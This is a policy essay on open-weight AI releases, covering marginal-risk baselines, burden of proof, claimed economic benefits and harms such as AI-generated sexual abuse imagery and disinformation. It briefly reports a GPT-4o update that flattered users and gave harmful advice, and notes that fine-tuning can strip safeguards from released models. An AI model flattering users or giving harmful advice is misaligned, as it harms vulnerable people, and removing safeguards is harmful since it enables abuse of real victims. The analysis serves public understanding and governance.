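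Open-weight releases are especially likely to trigger these rules. A company usually can't verify how capable a rival's closed model is or how well its safeguards work, but it can download an open-weight model and test both. Since nobody can recall the weights, the model stays in every later baseline. Open release can therefore add risk indirectly, by giving closed developers a reason to relax their own safeguards. An assessor who looks only at misuse of the open model will miss this.

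European transport regulators also use a relative test, but a stricter one. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Because the rule allows no increase, however small, applying it repeatedly can't raise the accepted level of risk.

### A fixed date and a running total

Defenders of marginal risk can answer the objection and keep the method by comparing every release with the technology available at the same fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives the example of a world with only the technology of 2023, and contrasts it with a baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which kind of baseline they use, and recommends that they do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, likewise distinguishes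 a fixed historical standard from an assessment of what each new model adds.

A regulator could also keep a running total of the rise in harm since the fixed date. If it allowed a rise of 30%, then in the invented example the first five releases would bring the total to 28% and the sixth would bring it to 34%, over the limit. Improvements in defence would lower the total. If better filters cut the harm by a fifth after the tenth release, the total would fall from 63% to about 30%.

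A fixed date solves the arithmetic, but it becomes harder to use as time passes, because criminals, defences and everyday habits all change for reasons unrelated to open-weight models. By 2026, an assessor can only estimate what fraud would look like had AI stopped at its 2023 level, and that estimate becomes less reliable each year.

The running total is also harsh on latecomers. The sixth developer in the example raises the risk by the same percentage as each of the first five did, but only the sixth is refused. Because the first five models remain available, the refusal prevents only the last 5% increase, and users lose all the benefits of the sixth model. Someone would also have to track every developer's releases, including those from countries that don't take part. Leaving out foreign releases would make the total wrong, but including them would let foreign developers use up the allowance.

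Another problem with counting releases expected from rivals is that, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, each company might behave recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will.

An assessor can limit these drawbacks by doing both calculations and using each for a different purpose. Comparing one release with the world as it is shows what refusing it would achieve. The running total shows whether the releases together have added too much risk. If they have, the remedy may be stronger defences instead of a ban on the next model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly recommends that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

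### What missing evidence proves

Kapoor and colleagues found that six studies did not, by themselves, show that open models increase risk. Because the studies are incomplete, they don't show that the risk is low either. Eiras and colleagues need evidence that it is, because their third premise is that the marginal risk is small.

A failure to find danger is good evidence of safety only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a release adds serious risk, and researchers then look for it and find nothing. If their methods would detect a serious risk nine times out of ten and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to about 9%. If they would detect it only twice in ten, it falls only to 44%. (These numbers are also invented.)

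Fraud with open-weight models is hard to detect. A victim can't tell which model wrote an email. The loss of oversight that makes open release risky also hides evidence of harm. Kapoor and colleagues recognise part of this problem and call for better ways to trace how people use models after release.

Even perfect records help little in judging the risk of rare disasters. If a model doubled the yearly chance of some catastrophe from 1% to 2%, the chance of five years without one would drop only from 95% to 90%. An uneventful period after release is therefore weak evidence about such risks, though it would be much stronger evidence about common crimes like phishing if the records were reliable.

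### Who has to prove their case

When the evidence is missing, the outcome depends on who has to provide it. Kapoor and colleagues place that burden on those who want restrictions. They advise governments to fund research first, then consider further measures once the uncertainty has fallen, if the marginal risk proves large enough to warrant concern. They also want strong justification for rules that weigh on open developers, who have little control over how others use their models. On this view, openness already has real benefits, and a government shouldn't give them up because of harms that nobody has demonstrated.

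The opposite approach puts the burden of proof on developers. In several safety-critical industries, a company must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ziosi and colleagues report growing support for requiring the same of developers of advanced AI. The main argument for applying this to open weights is that a developer can't take back a model it has published, but can still publish one it wrongly withheld. Users go without the benefits while they wait, but the developer can decide when to end the delay.

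A safety case can't rule out unknown risks, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that it may create false confidence when the risks are numerous or poorly understood. Safety cases are harder to write for open-weight models, because the developer has to cover every setting in which anyone might run the model and every change they might make to it. If regulators demanded proof of no added risk, hardly any capable model could pass.

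The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the open-weight developer Z.AI helped to write, assigns the burden of proof differently for different risks. It sets stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't intervene after release. But it leaves out the risk that people lose control of AI systems because, it says, there is no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. The framework is to include the risk if such evidence appears.

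The burden of proof can reasonably depend partly on the type of harm. Phishing produces many separate losses, defenders can adapt between attacks, and people could in principle measure and reduce the damage from a mistaken release, so those who want to restrict a model should show what it adds to the risk. When one successful attack could kill many people, the first evidence of actual misuse may be the disaster itself. The developer should then have to show before release that the model gives attackers little beyond what they already have, and state which baseline it used.

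## Counting the benefits and asking which depend on open release

An estimate of marginal risk has to be compared with the benefits. Eiras and colleagues describe fourteen near- and mid-term effects of open release in four areas: research and innovation, safety, access and equity, and society at large. Twelve are positive. The two negative ones are that people can make open models produce unsafe content, and that developers can't recall the models or force anyone to update them.

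### How the benefits arise

The first benefit is research. Someone who has a model's weights can see which parts of the model are active when it gives an answer, change those parts and watch what happens. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the answer, and the provider may hide even the probabilities the model gave to other possible words. Weights also let a second team repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. Eiras and colleagues credit open models with helping to produce Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts a model to human preferences with less computation than earlier methods.

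Safety research benefits in the same way, though not all of it needs the weights. Eiras and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 on the internal mechanisms of models, which needs the weights or something close to them. They also cite a study of how fine-tuning removes safeguards, in which Qi and colleagues included closed models by using a developer's own fine-tuning service. Some research on tampering can therefore be done without public weights, as long as the developer sells that service.

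The developer of a closed model sets the price of using it. Once a model's weights are public under a permissive licence, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it, and competition between these companies pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model.

Fine-tuning matters most where the original training data was scarce, as in small languages and specialised trades. Eiras and colleagues mention Latxa, a model for Basque, and LeoLM, a model for German. The owner of a closed model decides whether customers may fine-tune it.

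A downloaded model also gives its user independence and privacy. A supplier can break other companies' products by altering or retiring the closed model they are built on, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same. A hospital or bank can run the copy on its own network, so its records don't have to leave that network. The other listed benefits include help for low-income countries, public trust through transparency, fewer copyright disputes, and energy saved when developers reuse a trained model instead of training a new one.

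### Twelve to two is not a weighing

The score is weak evidence of whether the benefits outweigh the risks, because it depends on how finely the list divides them. Adaptation to neglected languages appears under customisation, global inequality and the needs of diverse communities. The hosting companies that make open models cheap and easy to use support two entries. Scams, harassment, sexual images and disinformation all fall under the single entry for unsafe content. Merging some entries and splitting others could reverse the score without any change in the actual benefits or risks.

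The list also gives no sizes or probabilities for the benefits, and several entries describe only what open models "could" do. Eiras and colleagues warn that their evidence is partial, but they still strongly support open release in the near and mid term, based on the list and their discussion of risks.

Benefits need a baseline as much as risks do, because a new open-weight model adds little benefit or risk if a similar one is already available. An assessor who weighs the benefits of all open models to date against the marginal risk of one release is comparing a total with an increment. A judgement on open release in general should compare total benefits with total risks, while a judgement on one model should compare only the benefits and risks that model adds.

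### What the savings studies measured

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of savings. It uses data on prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access that then handled just under 1% of the market. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure usage, and earned more than 95% of the revenue. Open models cost about 84% less on average and came within about 10% of closed models on benchmarks.

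Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers used a closed model even though a cheaper open one scored higher. They calculated what those customers would have saved by switching and scaled this up to the whole market, which one survey put at $35.1 billion for 2025. Their preferred estimate of the savings is $24.8 billion a year. MIT Sloan presents this as about $25 billion that the world economy could save.

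That figure is money that customers could have saved but didn't, so it is not a benefit that open release has delivered. Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more the existing users of open models would have paid for closed ones, and got between $350 million and $1.23 billion. This range is the realised benefit, and even the top of it is about a twentieth of the headline figure.

The unrealised sum may not be a loss either, because customers may have stayed with closed models for reliability, familiar tools or a trusted supplier. Nagle and Yue say their method can't separate these reasons, and they describe the sum as the implicit value customers place on them. In other respects the estimates are too low, because they leave out models that people run on their own machines, fine-tuned models and the knowledge that spreads from open work, which Nagle and Yue think could be worth more than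 everything they measured. Nagle works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

Use has shifted towards open models since then. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. On another marketplace, run by the web company Vercel, open-weight models rose from 13% of tokens in April to 56% in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. The realised savings are therefore probably well above the 2025 range.

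The savings are hard to estimate from these shares, however. Open-weight models accounted for only 14% of spending on Vercel's marketplace, so a closed token cost about eight times as much as an open one on average. But customers may send their easier work to cheaper models. Much of the open-weight use is also new, since weekly token use of the four companies' closed models nearly tripled on OpenRouter between January and July. A customer who would never have paid the closed price for a task doesn't save the full difference by using an open model.

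### What a cheap token leaves out

A model with published weights still costs money to use. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) points out that users swap the provider's fees for the cost of computing, engineering, maintenance and checking the results. Open and closed models should therefore be compared on the total cost of doing a job to the same fixed standard.

By that measure, open-weight models have a large advantage on less demanding work and a smaller one on the most demanding work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares models on difficult science questions. Open models gave the best results for the money at low and medium cost, while closed models made the fewest errors overall. Taboga reports that running a standard set of general tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier, and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29%. The same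 tests cost $640 with Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker closed model.

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions. The open-weight GLM-5 scored 0.322 at a cost of $2.07, and the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 at $20.68. A hospital might well pay ten times as much for that improvement, because both sums are trivial beside the cost of a wrong treatment. The paper also credits open-weight models with a more predictable safety profile, since most of them made fewer serious errors than the boldest closed models. That counts in favour of those particular models, but their caution doesn't come from having public weights, and a closed developer could train an equally cautious model.

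Other estimates of the economic benefit are weaker. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) states that Meta paid for a study of open-source AI by the Linux Foundation's research arm. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) quotes the study's finding that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much without open-source software, but that finding concerns ordinary software, not models. According to PyTorch, the study also found that about 63% of companies use open models, but this figure measures popularity, not value.

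*Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that few studies measure the economic effect of open-weight models, and infers a benefit from research on open science and open-source software. The comparison with software is loose because a large model, unlike an ordinary program, still costs a significant amount to run once someone has copied it.

### What downloads show about who benefits

Download counts capture some of the private use that marketplaces miss. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Cumulative downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. They wrote the report to encourage investment in open models, but they acknowledge that any request for a model's files counts as a download, including requests from automated software tests, while a company that downloads a model once and serves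 it to a million people may count only once.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Hugging Face staff, used stricter records that counted at most one download per user per day. It found 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 across 851,000 models of every kind, including image and speech models. The two totals look alike but measure different things, so comparing them would not give a sound estimate of growth.

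The sizes of the downloaded models are more informative than the download totals. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of downloads. Longpre and colleagues put the median downloaded model of 2025 at 406 million parameters. By comparison, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Automated tests inflate the download counts for small models, but the gap is so wide that much of the real activity must also involve small models.

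The main objection to open release is that its added risk grows as models become more capable. Some benefits grow too, such as the savings on difficult office work. But much of the experimenting and adapting that people do with open weights uses models far below the frontier, and it could continue if developers held back only their most capable models. This weakens the reply that the benefits of open release grow in step with its risks.

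### The openness scale

Eiras and colleagues count benefits on the assumption that developers publish everything, so it matters how much developers actually publish. Their scale grades each part of a model separately, from C1 to C5 for code and from D1 to D5 for data, which includes the weights. Parts graded C1 or D1 are unavailable to the public, and anyone may use parts graded C5 or D5 without restriction. The grades between cover limited access, such as through a paid service or under a restrictive licence.

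The scale grades a licence by awarding one point for each of five permissions:

1. to use the part for research
2. to use it commercially
3. to modify it freely
4. to hold copyright in a modified version
5. to publish that version under a different licence

Five points earn C5 or D5, four earn C4 or D4, and two or three earn C3 or D3. Meta's licence for Llama 3 gives the first and fourth permissions, and gives the second for services with up to 700 million monthly users. The Llama 3 weights therefore have three points and get D3.

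Grading 45 language models on this scale revealed large differences between parts of the same model. Mistral 7B has D5 for its weights but D1 for its original training data. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, has top grades for its weights, training data and training code. Few models are as open as Pythia, because developers who publish weights seldom also publish their training data and safety tests. The most open models were also among the weakest in a public contest where people compare two models' answers.

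The pattern seems to have worsened. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and only 39% in 2025. That year, for the first time, models with undisclosed training data were downloaded more than models that meet the strict definition of open source.

Part of the fall comes from a change in which models people download. In the early years, most downloads were of small models that classify text or images, whose makers usually published their data. People then moved to generative models, whose makers were already secretive in 2024. Nvidia is one exception. According to Taboga, it has published training data and recipes for some of its Nemotron models. Longpre and colleagues' figures cover training data, so they don't show whether developers now publish more of their safety tests.

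### Which benefits follow from weights alone

An assessor can therefore ask, for each benefit on the list, whether the weights are enough to deliver it and whether a closed developer could deliver it too.

| Benefit | Needed besides the weights | What a closed developer could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Studying how a model works inside | Nothing, unless the aim is to trace a behaviour to its source in the training data | Deeper access for selected researchers |
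| Lower prices | A permissive licence and competing hosts | Price cuts |
| Adaptation to a language or trade | Suitable text and some skill | A fine-tuning service, within limits |
| Keeping records private | Hardware of one's own | Installation on the customer's premises |
| Independence from one supplier | Hardware or a choice of hosts | A long contract, at best |
| Checking training data for bias or abuse | The training data | The training data |
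| Settling copyright disputes | The training data, or a full list of it | The same |

In copyright disputes, open weights can help an author show that a model was trained on her book, but they are neither sufficient nor necessary. She can download the weights and try to make the model recite passages. If it does, that is evidence that the developer used the book, but if it doesn't, the developer may still have used it, because models repeat only some of what they learn from. Only the training data would settle the matter, and most open-weight developers don't publish it. A closed developer could publish a list of its training data without releasing its weights.

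The same is true of much of the public trust that Eiras and colleagues expect from transparency, as far as that trust depends on documents about data and testing. When only the weights are released, an assessor should leave out these benefits or count only a fraction of them. The benefits for cost, adaptation, privacy, independence and research on model internals still count.

### The same benefits by other means

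In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) base an objection on the second question. They accept that openness has so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI. But they argue that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that society could then pursue the same goals in less risky ways.

Seger and colleagues consider other ways to reach three goals of open release, which are outside scrutiny, faster progress and shared control. A developer could invite scrutiny by letting auditors test a model before release, as OpenAI did when the Alignment Research Center examined GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. It could also pay the public for reporting safety problems. It could give trusted researchers more freedom to fine-tune a model than ordinary customers have, through a "research API", or let a few vetted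 groups download the weights. Staged release would let developers watch how people use weaker versions before they publish stronger ones. To share control, Seger and colleagues propose bringing more people into decisions about how companies build and govern AI, which would address the companies' power more directly than letting people download a model.

An obvious objection is that all of this depends on the developer, who chooses who gets access, can end it, and sets the price. Seger and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that a company might pick a friendly auditor or shut out researchers whose findings could embarrass it, and they want governments to consider mandatory audits. They also admit that a vetted group may leak the weights, and that people without full access to a model will find fewer of its faults. These weaknesses matter more for some benefits than for others.

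### Testing the reply on research into model internals

Alternatives to open release could provide much of this benefit. A research service could let selected teams inspect and alter a model's internal activity. Auditors could do the same before release, when their findings are most useful and open weights are not yet available.

Outside research on a closed model depends on the developer's permission, whereas a student with an unfashionable idea can study an open-weight model without asking. Seger and colleagues agree that finding unexpected behaviour takes a large and varied pool of people. A developer can also withdraw a model. When OpenAI took back the GPT-4o update that flattered its users, it protected them, but an outside team looking for the cause inside the model would have lost access to it. A law could require developers to grant access and to keep old versions for study, which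 would address both problems better than a company's promise.

How much withholding one model would harm research depends on what the researchers want to know. They can study many questions about how language models work in any reasonably capable model, and plenty of such models are already public. But some abilities appear only in the strongest models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous, so the reasons for and against publishing them are both stronger. For these models, giving vetted researchers access can partly substitute for open release.

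### Testing the reply on private and adapted use

Suppose a hospital wants a model that can read its patients' records, knows its local language and will behave the same way next year. Auditors and research services don't meet these needs. Eiras and colleagues note that some closed developers install models on a customer's own premises. That would solve the privacy problem, but the developer chooses which customers to do it for, and may not choose a hospital in a poor country or one that works in a language with few speakers.

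The hospital also depends on its supplier's decisions. If the supplier retires the model, staff must test its successor before using it with patients. The supplier can also change its prices. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a project that uses models to turn mathematics textbooks into computer-checkable proofs. The researchers pay $1,200 a month for six subscriptions. One 13-hour run at the normal metered price cost them about $1,300, and a month at that rate would cost about $70,000. They doubt that the subscription price will last and have begun to try open-weight models for part of the work. Cyber defenders have a similar reason to consider open-weight models, since one matched the best closed models on a threat-analysis test in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) for under a tenth of the cost.

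The reply to Seger and colleagues therefore succeeds for private and adapted use, with two qualifications. First, many institutions want a supplier they can hold to a contract, and downloading a model's weights doesn't give them one. Taboga observes that banks, hospitals and public bodies need guarantees on data handling and legal liability. Second, a hospital that gets these guarantees from a company hosting an open-weight model depends on a supplier again, although it can change hosts and keep the same model.

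The other qualification is that downloading a model does not guarantee access to better ones later. In February 2026, 69% of new adaptations of open language models on Hugging Face were based on Alibaba's Qwen family, by Lambert and Brand's count. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, users would keep the ones they have but would have to look elsewhere for better ones. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate gains from openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to a model's owner. The supply of open models therefore depends on companies' hopes of longer-term gains, which they may give up.

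The hospital and the proof-checking project need a steady supply of good open-weight models, not the newest one on the day it is ready. They would still have that supply if the riskiest models were delayed by some months. Nagle and Yue's figures for realised savings allow a rough estimate of what such a delay would cost. If every open model had been unavailable for three months of 2025, users would have paid roughly $90 million to $310 million more. Holding back one new model while all the earlier ones stay available would cost less at the same level of use. The estimate leaves out private use and lost research, and heavier use since 2025 will have raised it.

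## Judging near-term harms from abuse imagery, disinformation and harmful advice

Judging open models means weighing their benefits against particular harms. Eiras and colleagues review eleven threats associated with generative AI and argue that public debate exaggerates them. Their approach suits attacks that must reach many people to succeed, but it misses harm done to one victim at a time, most clearly through AI-generated sexual images.

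### Rating threats by safeguards and skill

Eiras and colleagues first divide the threats into informational and material ones. Informational threats arise mainly online and include fraud, cyber attacks, disinformation, intellectual property theft and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. Material threats involve physical things, such as explosives or nuclear weapons. An attacker needs controlled materials, special equipment and a means of delivery, none of which a model can supply.

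Informational attacks lack these barriers, but Eiras and colleagues argue that large ones leave traces. Someone who tried to swing an election with false stories would need many social media accounts and would cause unusual network traffic, which platforms and network operators have long experience detecting.

For each threat, the paper rates existing safeguards and the skill and resources an attacker would need to get past them. It gives separate skill ratings for an attack on one ordinary person and an attack "at scale", meaning on the thousands or millions of people whom someone would have to reach to sway public opinion. These are the ratings for four of the informational threats:

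| Threat | Safeguards at scale | Skill needed against one person | Skill needed at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial fraud | Excellent | Low to medium | Very high |
| Disinformation | Excellent | Low | Very high |
| Deepfakes | Excellent | Low | Very high |
| Intellectual property | Good | Medium | Very high |

The paper also rates safeguards against cyber attacks as excellent and those against biological weapons as very good. All its ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements.

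The table has a column for the skill needed to harm one person but none for the safeguards that protect one person. For deepfakes, the missing rating matters most. Suppose 50,000 people (an invented number) each make a sexual image of a different person they know, leaving 50,000 victims. None of the culprits needed more than the "low" skill in the table, and they had no network of fake accounts for a platform to notice. Someone who makes an image at home and shows it to a few classmates may cause no detectable traffic.

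Harm of this kind can be common without being "at scale" in the paper's sense. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins and colleagues, cites a survey in which 13% of British teenagers said they had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. That figure may include teenagers who were not the person shown, so the number of victims is probably lower.

### Counting synthetic child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives the best running count of synthetic child sexual abuse material. The Foundation is a British charity whose analysts are legally permitted to view such material to get it removed from the internet. In 2025 they judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic child sexual abuse. They found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before. They put 65% of these videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43%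 of criminal videos made without AI. Girls made up 97% of the victims shown in the illegal AI images.

The total grew much more slowly than the number of videos, rising by 14% from 2024 according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the analysts counted the same way in both years, the number of still images fell by about a third, and video accounts for all of the growth. According to a news summary listed on the foundation's *3,500 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos discovered last year*, analysts found more AI images between January and June 2026 than in all of 2025.

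AI material is still a small part of what the Foundation handles. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 491 reports containing such material in 2025, up from 193. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) says the Foundation confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images of all kinds that year. About 0.16% of reports therefore involved realistic AI material.

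These figures include only what analysts found, which depends partly on where they looked, and omit anything people make and keep on their own computers. They could therefore be far too low. The harm can be serious even if the share is small, because some offenders train models on photographs of real abuse, and the new images victimise the same children again.

### How much comes from open-weight models

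The Foundation's totals don't identify the tools that made the images, and offenders can often strip out the data that would. Casper and colleagues address the question most directly, saying that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material, but they give no percentage.

In December 2025 the Foundation's analysts found 202 custom models on offer in one forum on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. Some of the models produced likenesses of known abuse victims. Such models are small files that work without an internet connection, so people can still share them privately after a website removes them.

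In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins and colleagues studied the open trade in similar files that depict adults. They examined the names, descriptions and tags of thousands of models on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai, including 15,349 variants of the open-weight image models Stable Diffusion and Flux. They found that 96% of the models made to imitate a real person targeted women, and that many were clearly intended to produce intimate images without consent. This method can't measure how many images people made, and it would miss any model with an innocent name, but it shows that people adapt open weights for this purpose in large numbers.

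Much of the abuse of adults also passes through websites and apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that between December 2025 and March 2026, YouTube and X directed more than 5.7 million users to "nudify" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs (reported in the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse*, 2026). Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found that 109 of the 155 face-swapping apps they tested from Apple's and Google's stores could make nude deepfakes (reported in beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores*, 2026).

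Some of this may involve open models, because an app can run a downloaded model on its own servers without its users knowing. The figures show how people reach the tools, not whether the tools depend on open weights.

*Unmoderated by Design*, by the European non-profit AI Forensics, gives a closer comparison. The group audited Spaces, the ready-made tools that anyone can run on Hugging Face from a browser. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools undressed a woman on a plain request. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. The testers used an AI-generated picture, so they harmed no real woman. They also monitored requests from other users. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about one in twenty of all those monitored, targeted a minor.

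Closed services fail too. The Grok chatbot on X briefly let users make sexualised images of real people, and the outrage led to the European ban described below. A fair baseline for judging open models must include such failures. However, the operator of a closed service can correct them, while the custom models on the dark web will keep working.

The premise that open release adds little risk therefore fails for this harm, although nobody has measured how much risk it adds. In 2024, Kapoor and his co-authors judged the marginal risk of sexual images of real people to be considerable, and the later evidence strengthens that judgement. That evidence also counts against Eiras and colleagues' prediction that attackers would lose interest in older open models once closed models with better safeguards appeared.

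The objection that marginal risk grows with capability is only partly right here. Much of the harm came from image models that were modest by 2026 standards, so holding back only the most capable models would not have prevented it. But realistic video was a new capability, and it accounts for the growth in the Foundation's count. One more open-weight model adds little risk for still images because many are already in circulation, while each improvement in the realism or ease of use of video models may add more.

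A narrow restriction would sacrifice little of the benefit of open release. A hospital that needs privacy or a community that needs a model in its own language doesn't need a tool that makes fake nude images of real people. An assessor can therefore oppose releasing an image model without safeguards and still accept most of the case for open release.

### Disinformation

In 2024 many people feared that open models would flood elections with cheap, convincing lies. Kapoor and colleagues thought more capable models might produce more persuasive and better-targeted disinformation, but the disinformation study they scored did not give adequate evidence of marginal risk.

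Judging safeguards "at scale" makes more sense for disinformation than for sexual images, because a false story can't swing an election unless many people see it. Besides writing the story, its author needs accounts that platforms don't close and readers who believe it. As with phishing, making the writing easier changes little if the other steps are the main obstacles.

The developer of a closed model can shut the account of a customer who uses it to generate thousands of false stories. Open release removes that control. Social media platforms' controls still work, because they look for suspicious accounts and traffic, whichever model wrote the text. The added risk therefore depends on how many disinformation campaigns closed developers stop that platforms would have missed. To measure it, researchers would need to know which models real campaigns used, and nobody keeps that record for open-weight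 models.

This makes it plausible that the marginal risk is small but doesn't prove it. Eiras and colleagues base their "excellent" rating on decades of work on network security rather than on an estimate of how many campaigns go undetected. They also assume that running many accounts takes a lot of labour and leaves obvious traces. A model that could run thousands of believable accounts by itself would weaken their argument, so the objection about growing capability applies here as it does to automated phishing.

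Political deepfakes can also do harm without deceiving voters. People used Grok to make fake pictures of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Such pictures can humiliate a politician even if everyone knows they are fake, so they belong with the harms to individuals. In this case, a closed service produced them.

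### Harmful advice to vulnerable people

Eiras and colleagues' table has no row for harmful advice, and its columns would not suit one because they rate an attacker's skill. When a chatbot encourages a distressed person to self-harm, there may be no attacker. The user is the victim, and the developer did not intend the result.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that gave users bad advice. Keeping the model's weights private did not prevent the bad advice, but it limited how long the faulty version stayed in use.

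How much this matters depends on who runs the model. Someone in distress is more likely to open a chat app than to install a model. If the app uses an open-weight model, the company behind it can replace a faulty version about as easily as OpenAI did, provided it notices the fault and wants to fix it. Open release adds the most risk when an operator chooses a model that refuses nothing, or when vulnerable people run such a model themselves.

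Developers can do little to prevent this in advance. Casper and colleagues report that removing whole scientific fields from the training data can create a lasting safeguard, because the missing knowledge is hard to put back. Removing examples of a simple tendency, such as toxicity or going along with harmful requests, doesn't have the same lasting effect. A developer that publishes a chatbot's weights should therefore assume that someone can make it give harmful advice, however carefully it was trained.

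The GPT-4o case shows that this harm can occur without open release, but one case is not enough to establish how often open and closed models cause it. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who use similar apps built on each kind of model.

### Image abuse as a test of governance

Some people accept open release only if governance keeps pace with what the models can do. Image abuse should be an easy test of that condition because the harm is obvious and hardly anyone defends it. Website hosts, developers and lawmakers have all responded to it.

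Hosting sites had rules early on but enforced them poorly. Hugging Face forbids non-consensual sexual content and any sexual content involving minors. Even so, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there for making pornographic images of female celebrities. By mid-2026 only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking their output. On 30 July a member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to ask the company what review such tools had gone through before their public release.

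Hugging Face hosts more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces, by AI Forensics' count, so its staff can't examine each one by hand. But the audit found failures among the most popular tools, where checks would take the least work and be most useful. These tools also run on Hugging Face's own site, so they are within its control.

Developers can clean their training data. Casper and colleagues describe filtering out images of child abuse as a widely recognised precaution, although blocking risky sources is common but not standard. The Internet Watch Foundation warns that removing illegal images may not be enough, because a model can combine ideas it learned separately and others can fine-tune it later. Cleaning also does nothing about models that are already public.

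Criminal law has long covered many of the images but has been slower to cover the tools that generate them. In the UK, AI-generated child abuse images are illegal however someone makes them. In February 2025 the government announced an offence of making, possessing or supplying a model designed to generate them. The bill to create the offence was still in the House of Lords in March 2026, when the Foundation published its report. At that time the United States had no federal law aimed at such models, and the EU was still negotiating one.

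The EU acted faster through the AI Act, its main law on AI. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds AI systems that generate child abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, to the Act's list of banned practices. Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the law if its system is meant to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Users break the law only if they set out to make such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

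The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows. But the ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights may not count as one. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, thinks the ban could apply to someone who adapts a general model and offers a finished tool for undressing people in images, but is less sure that it covers distributing weights alone.

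The condition about technical modification leaves another gap. If a developer publishes an image model with reasonable safeguards and a stranger removes them by fine-tuning, the stranger is responsible and the developer probably isn't, provided the change counts as significant modification. This seems fair to the developer, but the stranger may be anonymous and outside Europe. Under the regulation, regulators should also take open-source release into account when they judge what a provider must do after someone bypasses its safeguards. This provision recognizes that the provider can't repair copies it no longer controls.

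Enforcement began unevenly. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still available on the day the ban took effect, according to research reported by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the required regulators fifteen months after the deadline. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It did not list the sites that host the models, although Stan had identified those sites months earlier as the ban's weak point. The Commission's guidelines on applying the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

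| Date | Harm or response |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Internet Watch Foundation publishes its first report on AI-generated abuse images |
| February 2025 | The UK government announces an offence aimed at the models |
| End of 2025 | The Foundation's count of AI-generated abuse videos for the year reaches 3,443, up from 13 |
| March 2026 | The UK offence is still before Parliament |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU adopts its ban |
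| 2 December 2026 | The EU ban starts to apply |

The EU ban began to apply just over three years after the Foundation's first report. Less than five months of that came after the ban was adopted, so most of the delay came before lawmakers had agreed to act. A scandal at a closed service finally prompted them to act, although people had been using open-weight models for the same abuse for years.

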